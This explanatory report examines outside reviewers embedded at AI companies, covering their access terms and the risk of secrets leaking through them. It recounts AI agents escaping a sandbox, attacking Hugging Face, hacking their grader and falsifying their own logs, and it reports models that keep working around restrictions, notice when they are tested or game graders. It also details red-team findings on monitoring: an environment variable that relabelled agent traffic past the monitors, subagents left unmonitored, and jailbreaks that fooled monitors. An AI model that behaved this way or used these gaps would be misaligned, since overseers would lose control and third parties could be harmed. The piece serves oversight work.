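# Outside reviewers working inside AI companies: trust, leaks and the incentive to hide damaging findings

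## What an embedded reviewer is and how AI companies came to host them

An embedded reviewer is a person from an outside organisation who works inside an AI company to assess the risks of its systems. The reviewer works in the company's offices, on its equipment, and can see some of what its staff see, including unreleased models, records of how they were trained and logs of what they did in daily use. The reviewer's organisation then publishes a report, though the company usually has the right to remove confidential material first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began hosting such reviewers in 2026.

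Banks and nuclear power stations have had inspectors on their premises for decades. The practice is newer in AI, and its vocabulary is still changing. People use "embedded evaluator", "embedded assessor" and "embedded assessment" for much the same thing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), written largely at the research institute GovAI, gives the most careful definition. The paper proposes giving reviewers as much access to internal systems, staff and unpublished information as employees who do similar risk work, or as senior researchers in alignment, the effort to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. This is usually called employee-like access.

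A reviewer could work in a company's building and still see rather little, and could in theory have an employee's access from home, as remote staff do. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have people on site for six weeks, but it warned in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access would not be comparable to an employee's.

The arrangement also creates a conflict between access and disclosure. The public gains most from a reviewer who sees a great deal and can talk about it. But the more freely a reviewer can talk, the more reason the company has to show them little, or to avoid investigating awkward questions so that there are no findings to see.

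### How outsiders tested models before

Until 2026, outsiders mostly tested models through an API (application programming interface), a remote connection over which a program sends the model text and receives its reply. Shortly before releasing a nearly finished model, a company would give a few groups access so they could look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced or "frontier" models, did this for GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. In 2024, Google let outside groups test a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks, with the safety filters turned down if they wished. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the purpose of such work is to confirm, or add evidence to, the company's claims about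 a model's critical abilities and safeguards.

The method was still in use in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint over an API, along with a "railfree" variant, the model's raw chain of thought, a set-up guide and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before METR could publish it.

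A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training. Because training changes a model gradually, a series of checkpoints can show a reviewer when a bad habit began, while the final copy can only show that it exists. A railfree variant lacks safeguards that the public version has. The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, and it can give a reviewer a clue to why the model did something. A "raw" chain of thought is one that nobody has summarised or tidied.

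An internal-only model is one the company uses but has not released. The scope of a review is the agreed list of models, systems, records and questions it covers. A redaction right is the company's contractual right to have information removed from a report before publication.

AI companies shared internal documents with outside reviewers before they let reviewers work in their offices. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR received the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of an internal critique and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then joined a pilot, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* draws on models and information that they shared for it. METR assessed the companies rather than products about to go on sale, and designed the pilot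 to run at intervals regardless of release schedules.

### What remote tests could not reach

The most obvious weakness of the API test was its timing. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. A test shortly before release therefore comes after the company has already started using the model, often as an agent (a model that carries out long tasks by running programs and using tools on its own).

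OpenAI has described one such case, involving an internal-only model that could work on a problem for a very long time and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in mathematics. When the model hit a restriction, it often kept trying to get around it, whereas earlier models tended to stop and report back. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI discovered the problem during a limited, monitored rollout to staff, then halted access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before restoring restricted access. OpenAI concluded that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. The company caught this problem itself, and outsiders learned of it because the company chose to disclose it.

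Much of the danger also lies outside the model. Whether an agent can do harm depends on which systems it can access, whether anyone reads its logs, and how staff respond to alarms. A reviewer who has only API access can't see any of this.

A tester also cannot be sure that a model behaves normally under test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies deception in AI models, warned of "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. A deceptive model with this ability could look harmless until its release. Apollo Research concluded that testers need deeper access than a chat with the finished product.

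Training is the hardest part to judge from outside. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader, often another program, scores the attempts. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in joint work that as this training goes on, models can come to favour what the grader scores highly over what the user has asked for. A tester with only the final version might notice this but would struggle to tell which stage of training had caused it. Apollo Research has argued that an independent party could examine sensitive information about training and report only its conclusion. It concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than an outsider can, but says an outsider can bring special skill in detecting scheming (a model covertly working against its developers). It adds that building this skill is worthwhile only if several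 companies give the outsider access.

Until July 2026, all this was an argument among specialists. That month, models in an internal OpenAI test got around the restrictions of their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep them away from the internet. They broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a public library of AI models and datasets. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), described a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the grader that was scoring it. Nobody was harmed and the economic damage was small, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could do catastrophic damage. He worried that a swarm of this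 kind might be only six to twelve months away from being able to seize control of the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Outsiders had no way to see this coming because everything that mattered was inside OpenAI. An API test shows how a model responds to what the tester sends it, but not how a large group of agents behaves on a long internal task or whether the company's sandbox would contain them. No outsider had examined that sandbox. There was no embedded reviewer at OpenAI, so the best evidence on whether one would have caught the weakness in time comes from a small exercise at Anthropic four months earlier.

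### The first visits and the September pledges

In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic red-teaming (attacking to find faults) some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own internal agents. METR reported that the exercise found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. Charnock and colleagues count it as the first embedded assessment at a frontier AI company. In three weeks, one person found weaknesses in the kind of defence that failed at OpenAI in July, which is a fairly strong point in favour of embedding reviewers. But this was a single trial, on a part of the system that both sides had picked in advance.

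The next visit came after the break-in, when METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August to establish what the agents had done. Charnock and colleagues report that the conditions were poor. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An investigation after the fact, in which the company decides what the investigators can open, differs considerably from having a reviewer in the building beforehand.

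Amodei's September essay proposed slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. It set out three steps: embedded reviewers at every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The reviewers would check that the company kept to its safety practices and promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and the resulting models. Amodei called embedding reviewers the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable, since rivals have little reason to believe such a promise if nobody independent can look inside the company.

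OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on September 12 by pledging that independent evaluators would have employee-like access at OpenAI too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Those concerns don't make the proposal wrong, but the companies were designing their own inspections. For example, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that on September 22 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to work to, including time for the company to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it.

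A week later, more companies made a vaguer promise. On September 29 the heads of several AI companies met President Trump at the White House over an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six firms had signed a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia at the meeting, and adds that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "police yourselves". According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that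 pledge with the old API tests, which is less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

### The teams that moved in

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Boero put the team at six people in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and stressed that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that they had company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could require some redactions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

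Anthropic says it lets outside reviewers in because it wants to account publicly for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A reviewer can read this material and pass on evidence and a reasoned judgement, but the public has to trust the reviewer because it cannot see the documents itself.

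Two METR reports from the following weeks show how much "outside review" could still vary at one company. On October 20, METR published a short review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained that they had worked from that document alone, on terms that predated the October announcement, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, but with so little access, METR had little that Anthropic would want removed. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on a high level of access to judge how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted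 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, whose tasks differ a good deal.

Apollo Research has the largest embedded team of known size. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Their task is to find out whether training encourages models to subvert the people and systems meant to control them, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

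METR will first examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and it can set its own priorities. The two organisations have also tentatively agreed on a second assessment, which would cover monitoring.

Transluce, which studies AI behaviour and builds tools for overseeing it, starts its six weeks in early December. Its staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The models they may use include at least one that is internal-only. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

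The company Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and will report their findings mainly to OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work, which seems right. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but helping the host improve its product is a different job from reporting to the public on whether the product is safe.

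In November OpenAI had more organisations signed up than Anthropic had at work in October, but it had delivered less of what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said that the access fell well short of an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the choice of partners, noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge of September 12. OpenAI has plausibly done what it said it would under the accord, but so far it has not done what Altman promised.

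As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the other large developers, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, had brought reviewers into their offices. Charnock and colleagues record general support for embedded reviewers from xAI's Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord, but Microsoft is not among the six signatories that Open Magazine lists. Google and Meta shared models or information with METR for the pilot in February and March, half a year before the pledges. Amodei no longer seems to expect that example alone will persuade these companies to host reviewers. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed making embedded reviewers one of five elements of a federal law on frontier AI.

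## What reviewers may see and who sets the limits

A reviewer working inside a company still needs permission to open systems, question staff and read files. In 2026 the companies and the reviewers settled these permissions by contract. The companies had more bargaining power because they could always refuse to host reviewers.

### Systems, staff and documents

Charnock and colleagues divide the evidence a reviewer can gather into three channels: infrastructure (the company's working systems), personnel and documentation.

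Direct access to systems can reveal faults that files and interviews can't, because nobody at the company knows about them. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, for example, its tester found that changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it runs, let an agent's traffic bypass monitoring. Anthropic monitored only traffic that a labelling program attributed to Claude Code, its programming agent, and the change gave the traffic a different label. METR thought the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The tester also found a bug that left subagents, the helpers an agent starts for parts of a task, entirely unmonitored. Basic jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its rules) reliably fooled the monitors, even when they had a warning about the attack.

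These weaknesses were real, but METR (2026) judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on its model Opus 4.6. Testing an attack on a live monitor can set off false alarms or disrupt other people's work, so Charnock and colleagues suggest tagging the reviewer's traffic to let staff filter out the alerts.

Staff can tell a reviewer things that nobody has written down, such as how a procedure works on a busy day and where they suspect a gap. A reviewer who sits in on a meeting can also see whether managers make decisions the way the written policy says they do. In METR's review of four companies in early 2026, an Anthropic employee said the main defence against reward hacking (a model exploiting flaws in the grading to score well without doing the task) was to strengthen the training environments. That gives a reviewer a good idea of what to test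 first. But people may censor themselves in front of a reviewer, or move an awkward discussion somewhere the reviewer can't follow.

Documents such as incident logs let a reviewer see what a monitor caught over months and how staff responded to its alarms, which a live test of its current behavior can't show. Internal test results also let the reviewer check the method behind a reassuring figure, such as whether the company tested its monitors against weak attacks.

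Any of the three can mislead even if nobody lies. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. But the monitors that read models' chains of thought did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. A reviewer who had only the coverage report would have thought the gap was tiny. An engineer who ran those tests might have mentioned the exemption if asked, and a harmless trial attack during one of the tests would have shown that no alarm went off. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

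Reviewers cross-check mostly by comparing lists. They check whether each running agent appears in the monitoring records, or whether each incident that staff remember appears in the incident log. Anything that appears in one place but not the other needs an explanation. Even raw logs need to be cross-checked. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, they found techniques the agents had used to falsify the record of their own commands. Cross-checking fails if the company has selected the material in all three channels, because the same omission can then occur in all of them.

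### Whose access should a reviewer have?

Charnock and colleagues propose employee-like access, meaning that reviewers would see what the company's own risk staff or senior alignment researchers see. With this standard, unlike a fixed list, nobody has to foresee every system a reviewer will need. It also weakens some objections, because a company that trusts a new risk analyst with its incident log needs a further reason to keep that log from a reviewer working on a company laptop under the same security rules.

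More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations backed a similar standard in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated September 18. They asked for evaluators to have the same access as a company's "highly privileged employees", including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. They allowed exceptions for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

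A weakness of parity is that restrictions on employees also apply to the reviewer. If a company keeps its own risk team away from a project, a reviewer with the same permissions can't see it either. The same permissions also don't give the reviewer an employee's knowledge of where things are and whom to ask, which may have taken years to learn.

Parity therefore needs a rule for requests that nobody foresaw. Charnock and colleagues propose that the company grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the reviewer the reason. The company then has to justify each refusal, and the reviewer can respond to the reason given. If the company refuses a file because it contains customers' names, for example, the reviewer can ask for a copy without the names. The company still judges its own reasons, and Charnock and colleagues accept that the two sides may disagree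 about whether a request is necessary.

Apollo Research starts from the claim under test instead. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that reviewers try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer, and warns that embedded reviews may not amount to much if reviewers lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence in order to continue safely. They match the questions about subversion that its team is pursuing at OpenAI, and each needs different evidence:

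- Training did not reward subversion. To test this, a reviewer needs training data, training environments and a series of checkpoints.
- Strong tests do not bring it out. Here the reviewer needs the models and the freedom to design new tests.
- The model never attempted it in internal use. Only the logs of that use can bear on this.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, somebody would notice. That takes raw chains of thought and the monitors that read them.

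monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, break the subject of monitoring down in the same way, into six claims. The first is that monitors run wherever the company uses its models internally, the second that they would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and the third that the monitors can themselves be trusted, a fair worry when companies often build them from their own models.

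The two approaches should lead to much the same access if the reviewer decides what a claim requires. If the company decides, a claim-by-claim review can become very narrow. Apollo Research wants both approaches. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for employee-equivalent access, on the ground that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development than any test of a final checkpoint could cover.

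### Degrees of access

Reviewers can have many levels of access between an API test and full parity. One scale measures how far into the model a reviewer can look. At the lowest level, the reviewer sees only text. At higher levels, the reviewer can see logits (the scores a model gives to possible next words) and activations (the numbers it produces internally as it computes), and then can retrain the model or handle its weights (the stored numbers that define it).

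Another scale measures how much of the training process a reviewer can see. Charnock and colleagues take up Apollo Research's suggestion that early pilots start with tests that the reviewer writes and the developer runs on its own checkpoints. Later, the reviewer would inspect the training process more directly. A random sample of training environments is a useful step in between, because this material is commercially sensitive mainly in bulk.

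Reviewers' access can also be limited in time. A visit of fixed length is easy to plan but can end with questions still open, while a flexible one lasts until the reviewer has met agreed criteria. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because internal systems change so quickly that findings go out of date. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was planned for two days on site but took six.

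It also used about $400,000 worth of computing, because METR and Redwood Research needed AI to work through some 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Without that computing, permission to read the logs would have been of little use.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

The arrangements announced by November 2026 fall at quite different points on these scales.

| Reviewer and host | Extent | What the reviewer may see | Account of the terms |
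|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Amodei promised "ongoing access" | What Anthropic's internal risk teams can see, or close to it | Charnock and colleagues, on Amodei's commitment |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months, four claims in two stages | In the first stage: selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems and what they flagged, some researchers | OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes it |
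| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many past transcripts, safety documents | Transluce |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Samples of checkpoints, of recorded attempts at tasks and of monitoring records from that run | OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes it |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internals of models, through Goodfire's own platform | OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes it |

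Only Anthropic's commitment describes reviewers' access by comparison with an employee's. Most of what the public knows about its terms comes from Anthropic. But METR has since published an assessment that drew on a high level of access to the company, so the commitment has had some practical effect.

OpenAI's terms list what reviewers may see. METR has the most freedom within its list. It sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more, provided it stays within the one training run and the agreed resources. Transluce can ask for more access during its review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce doesn't mention any requirement that OpenAI explain a refusal, but it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It can also raise access disputes with OpenAI's executives and then with the Safety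 and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. This protection is useful if the committee can act within six weeks.

Transluce's list also includes models and documents but not interviews, so this last of the three channels may be almost unavailable. Goodfire's researchers examine the models more deeply than conversations or logs would allow, but mainly for OpenAI's own staff.

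Working on site doesn't guarantee reviewers the best access. In the February and March pilot, METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought, before any of those companies had a standing review team in its offices. Transluce will work inside OpenAI with access to a handful of models, at least one of which is internal-only.

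### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November OpenAI said assessors would receive only some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, described this as deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

That may well be accurate, but an employee's access is broad as well as deep. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the organisations seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Companies have a good reason to withhold some of it, because such channels mix safety matters with personal information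 and unrelated business plans, as Charnock and colleagues point out. But a company could open only the relevant channels. A reviewer who can't read any of them misses the ordinary complaints and half-formed worries from which an employee learns that something is wrong.

The reviewers' own descriptions are the best evidence. Transluce had already ruled out the comparison with an employee. Apollo Research announced only a "pilot towards" embedded evaluations, with scoped rules of access, and the wording seems deliberate. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo Research has said the terms do not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". This is hard to reconcile with the four claims OpenAI had announced,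 which extend to tests and internal use. Meinke may have meant only the first stage, but if the limit applies to the whole pilot, Apollo Research cannot do much of what OpenAI said it would do.

OpenAI has defended the narrow start by saying that standards are lacking and that access may deepen later. It also told NPR that it would share what it learns to help the industry develop good practice, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. An unfamiliar arrangement does go more smoothly when the first trial is small. Charnock and colleagues recognise that broad access creates work for engineers, security staff and lawyers, and that even one-off reviews can help two organisations trust each other.

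The point about standards is weaker. There was no agreed standard, but OpenAI could have adopted the terms in the September open letter or the GovAI paper. Anthropic had promised employee-like access before Altman made his pledge, without waiting for a standard. The lack of a standard might explain some confusion about details, but it doesn't explain why all four organisations got so much less access than an employee has.

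So OpenAI has not yet kept the pledge. Mowshowitz hoped the pilot would be a step toward the stronger commitment rather than a retreat from it. The follow-up assessment that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027 gives that hope some support, since it is meant to bring broader and deeper access, though they have not finalised the details. The terms of that assessment will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than anything it has said so far.

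The reviewers accepted weaker terms than they had asked for. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed the September letter in a personal capacity, and eight weeks later Transluce announced terms well short of what the letter requested. Apollo Research published its principles on September 30 and announced its pilot on November 16. Accepting was probably sensible, since a reviewer who refuses a limited offer learns nothing. But OpenAI could announce four respected partners while granting little of what they had asked for, which gives it less reason to grant more.

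### What a narrow review can establish

Suppose a company trains a model in four stages of reinforcement learning and lets a reviewer see the third. The reviewer draws 3,000 of the model's recorded attempts at random and finds no subversion. If a fraction *p* of all attempts in that stage contained subversion, the chance that none of the 3,000 did would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The reviewer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 contained subversion. If the stage had ten million attempts, nearly 10,000 could still contain it.

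This assumes the reviewer recognises subversion every time. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR result in which monitors that could read an agent's reasoning caught 80% of misbehaviour on average, while monitors that couldn't caught 52%. If the reviewer caught subversion at those rates, they could rule out a subversion rate above about one attempt in 800 with access to the reasoning, but only above about one in 520 without it. Access therefore affects how much the reviewer can conclude from finding nothing. The calculation also requires the 3,000 attempts to be drawn at random, so it is useless if the company picks them.

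Even a perfect sample covers only the third stage. The model may have learned a bad habit in an earlier stage that neither grew stronger nor showed up in the third, and the fourth may create a new one. Findings can also depend heavily on when a reviewer looks. During one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. A reviewer who saw only the beginning would have reported a figure near 2%. Later training can also hide a habit, if the model learns to phrase its reasoning innocently or stops writing it out.

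A clean result is even weaker evidence about the company's other models, which may have had different tasks and graders. Training records also cannot establish that a model behaved well in internal use. The reviewer would need the logs of that use. According to EconoTimes, researchers at Nightingale feared that Apollo Research might be unable to reach a definitive result at OpenAI. With access to only one part of one model's training, Apollo probably could not definitively support any reassuring claim about OpenAI's models in general.

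If a reviewer confirmed even one case in which a model's training rewarded subversion, that would refute the claim that this never happened for that model and show that the company's checks had missed it. The reviewer would then have good reason to ask which other models had trained with the same environment or grader. The records needed to answer that question would be outside the agreed scope, and the company would decide whether to open them.

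## How secrets can leak through a reviewer and what the safeguards do

Secrecy is the easiest reason for a company to give for refusing a reviewer's request, and it can be a good one. A reviewer with the same access as an employee learns things that competitors, criminals and foreign governments would pay for.

### What a company could lose

A model's weights are the most valuable secret to steal. Anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Companies also guard their training methods, how much computing power each model uses, their release plans and any security flaws they haven't fixed. The assessors at OpenAI may see much of this. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, they can receive checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each review needs.

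Some secrets are easier for a reviewer to carry out than others. The weights of a frontier model make up an enormous file that nobody can memorise, and copying it takes time and leaves traces on a network. A compute figure is a single number, which is easy to remember. Know-how is even harder to control. Charnock and colleagues distinguish explicit knowledge, such as a description of how a company develops its models, from tacit knowledge, such as how its engineers approach security problems or get better work out of agents. A reviewer can pick up tacit knowledge without noticing, and may later be unable to say where it came from. Learning that a method failed can also save a rival months of work. Searching a reviewer's laptop at the door doesn't stop the reviewer from leaving with this kind of knowledge.

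### How a secret gets out

Theft from the reviewer's own organisation is the most familiar danger. In August, METR (2026) described two narrow escapes it had that year. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. An AI had written much of the app's code, and a flaw in it silently switched the login off. An attacker found the server and asked an agent running there for its API key (the code that lets a program use a model), and the agent gave it. Over three weeks the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because it often runs very large tests and was used to odd error messages. The model's developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to notice.

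The key gave access only to public models. If it had given access to an unreleased model without safeguards, the attacker would have had three weeks to misuse that model.

In May, hackers who seemed to be after money, and perhaps access to frontier models, ran a sustained campaign against METR. They used agents to hunt for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their logins. METR had also left a database tool exposed by mistake, and the database held some output from restricted models that should not have been there. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had probed the same tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw, and believes that nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

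Reviewers on site can also learn things by accident. They may overhear talk of a project outside their scope or see it on somebody's screen, and staff may tell a person at the next desk what they wouldn't put in an email. OpenAI has partly reduced this risk with Apollo Research. NPR reported that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's reviewers, the reviewers must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

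A reviewer who learned a secret legitimately may still reveal it by accident, for example by naming a model in a calendar entry that appears on the screen outside a meeting room. Sweeping statements are also risky. If a person known to test unreleased models says that no company is close to some ability, listeners will assume that the remark is based on inside knowledge.

Declining to comment can also reveal a secret. Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 20% chance that an evaluator is testing a company's next model. If the evaluator's staff deny every false rumor and otherwise decline to comment, "no comment" means yes. If they always decline, the journalist's estimate stays at 20%. If they carelessly deny half of the false rumors, "no comment" raises the estimate to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 33%. Staff therefore have to decline even when the true answer is a harmless no. Disclosing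 limits on a review can leak secrets in the same way, because a reviewer who publicly complains of being refused a particular project's records confirms that the project exists.

One reviewer may work with several rival companies. In its pilot of early 2026, METR had non-public access at four competing developers within the same few weeks. Information can leak between companies without anyone sharing a document. For example, a reviewer who has seen an unusual monitoring method at one company may ask the next whether it has tried anything similar, which would reveal the idea. But experienced reviewers are useful largely because they can draw on what they saw elsewhere to recognize similar faults.

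A reviewer may later join a competitor and bring know-how along, perhaps without meaning to betray anyone. A reviewer may also leak on purpose, for money, under government pressure, or because they believe the public ought to know.

### METR's own rules

The reviewer's organisation has to provide much of the protection against slips, because the company isn't there when reviewers talk to friends or speak at conferences. METR published an outline of its rules in February 2026, and they are strict for a research group.

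METR sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". The levels cover its relations with AI companies, its policy work and its funding, as well as access to models. At the most restricted level, only the researchers working on an evaluation may know about the model, including which company made it and when it will be tested. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and to its maker as the playful-panda lab, even when everyone in the conversation knows the real names. People who always use the codename don't have to judge each time who might be listening.

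Only the researchers on an evaluation can prompt the model or see its output. They work on a secret copy of METR's testing code so that colleagues can't guess what is being tested from changes to the shared version. The names of documents and message channels begin with their confidentiality level, and staff can't share a document outside METR unless they explicitly mark it for external sharing.

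METR's staff may comment on AI companies using only public information, and should say that they are doing so. They may point out that a company's published safety framework lacks something METR recommends, but should avoid saying that a company "has nothing that comes close" to some ability, except in official statements. METR also warns them about rooms with poor soundproofing, betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge, and confirming that METR does *not* have access to something.

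New METR staff go through background and reference checks, then one-to-one training in which a colleague plays someone trying to get information out of them. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses, reviews what went wrong, and publicly thanks people inside the organisation for being careful. This should make people more willing to admit a mistake while there is still time to limit the damage.

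METR's technical rules are typical of a cautious technology firm. Most services accept logins only from approved devices, METR's computers run only approved programs, and an automatic system escalates any alert left unresolved for 12 hours. METR tests and audits its security at least once a year and gets ongoing advice from outside experts. These measures helped METR get SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an auditor found its controls suitably designed on a given date. A Type II report would also cover whether the controls worked over a period of months.

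The March theft tested these rules within weeks of their publication. The researcher had put a METR key on a personal server, which METR's controls on devices and programs didn't cover. But the researcher had no access to anything sensitive, so the thief didn't get any either. Dividing up the secrets worked despite the carelessness. It worked less well in May, because restricted material had ended up in a database meant for unrestricted material, and METR was partly lucky. METR has since hired a security lead, tightened its rules on personal equipment, and separated its public services from its internal systems.

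### What the company's safeguards stop

A host company has its own safeguards, most of them taken from industries with longer experience of inspectors. In American patent cases, the other side's experts read source code on the owner's secured computers, without making copies, and somebody logs each inspection. The European Central Bank's inspectors get a lockable office in the bank they are visiting and can read its systems but not change them. Each of these measures prevents only some kinds of leak.

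| Safeguard | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Company-owned devices | Theft from the reviewer's own laptop or network | Anything the reviewer remembers |
| Locked rooms and separate offices | Overheard talk, screens seen in passing | Meetings the reviewer has good reason to attend |
| Least necessary access | Browsing in unrelated files; a thief also gains less from a stolen account | Secrets that fall within the scope |
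| Activity logs | Bulk copying and odd searches, provided that somebody reads the logs | Conversation and ordinary reading |
| Screening of notes | Written details leaving the building | Memory |
| Vetting | People with visible ties to a rival or a foreign government | Honest people who slip; people whose loyalties change later |
| Non-disclosure agreements | Deliberate leaks by people with something to lose | Theft, slips, and leaks that nobody can trace |
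| Cooling-off periods | Fresh know-how reaching a rival through a new job | Know-how that stays useful for longer; talk with friends at a rival |

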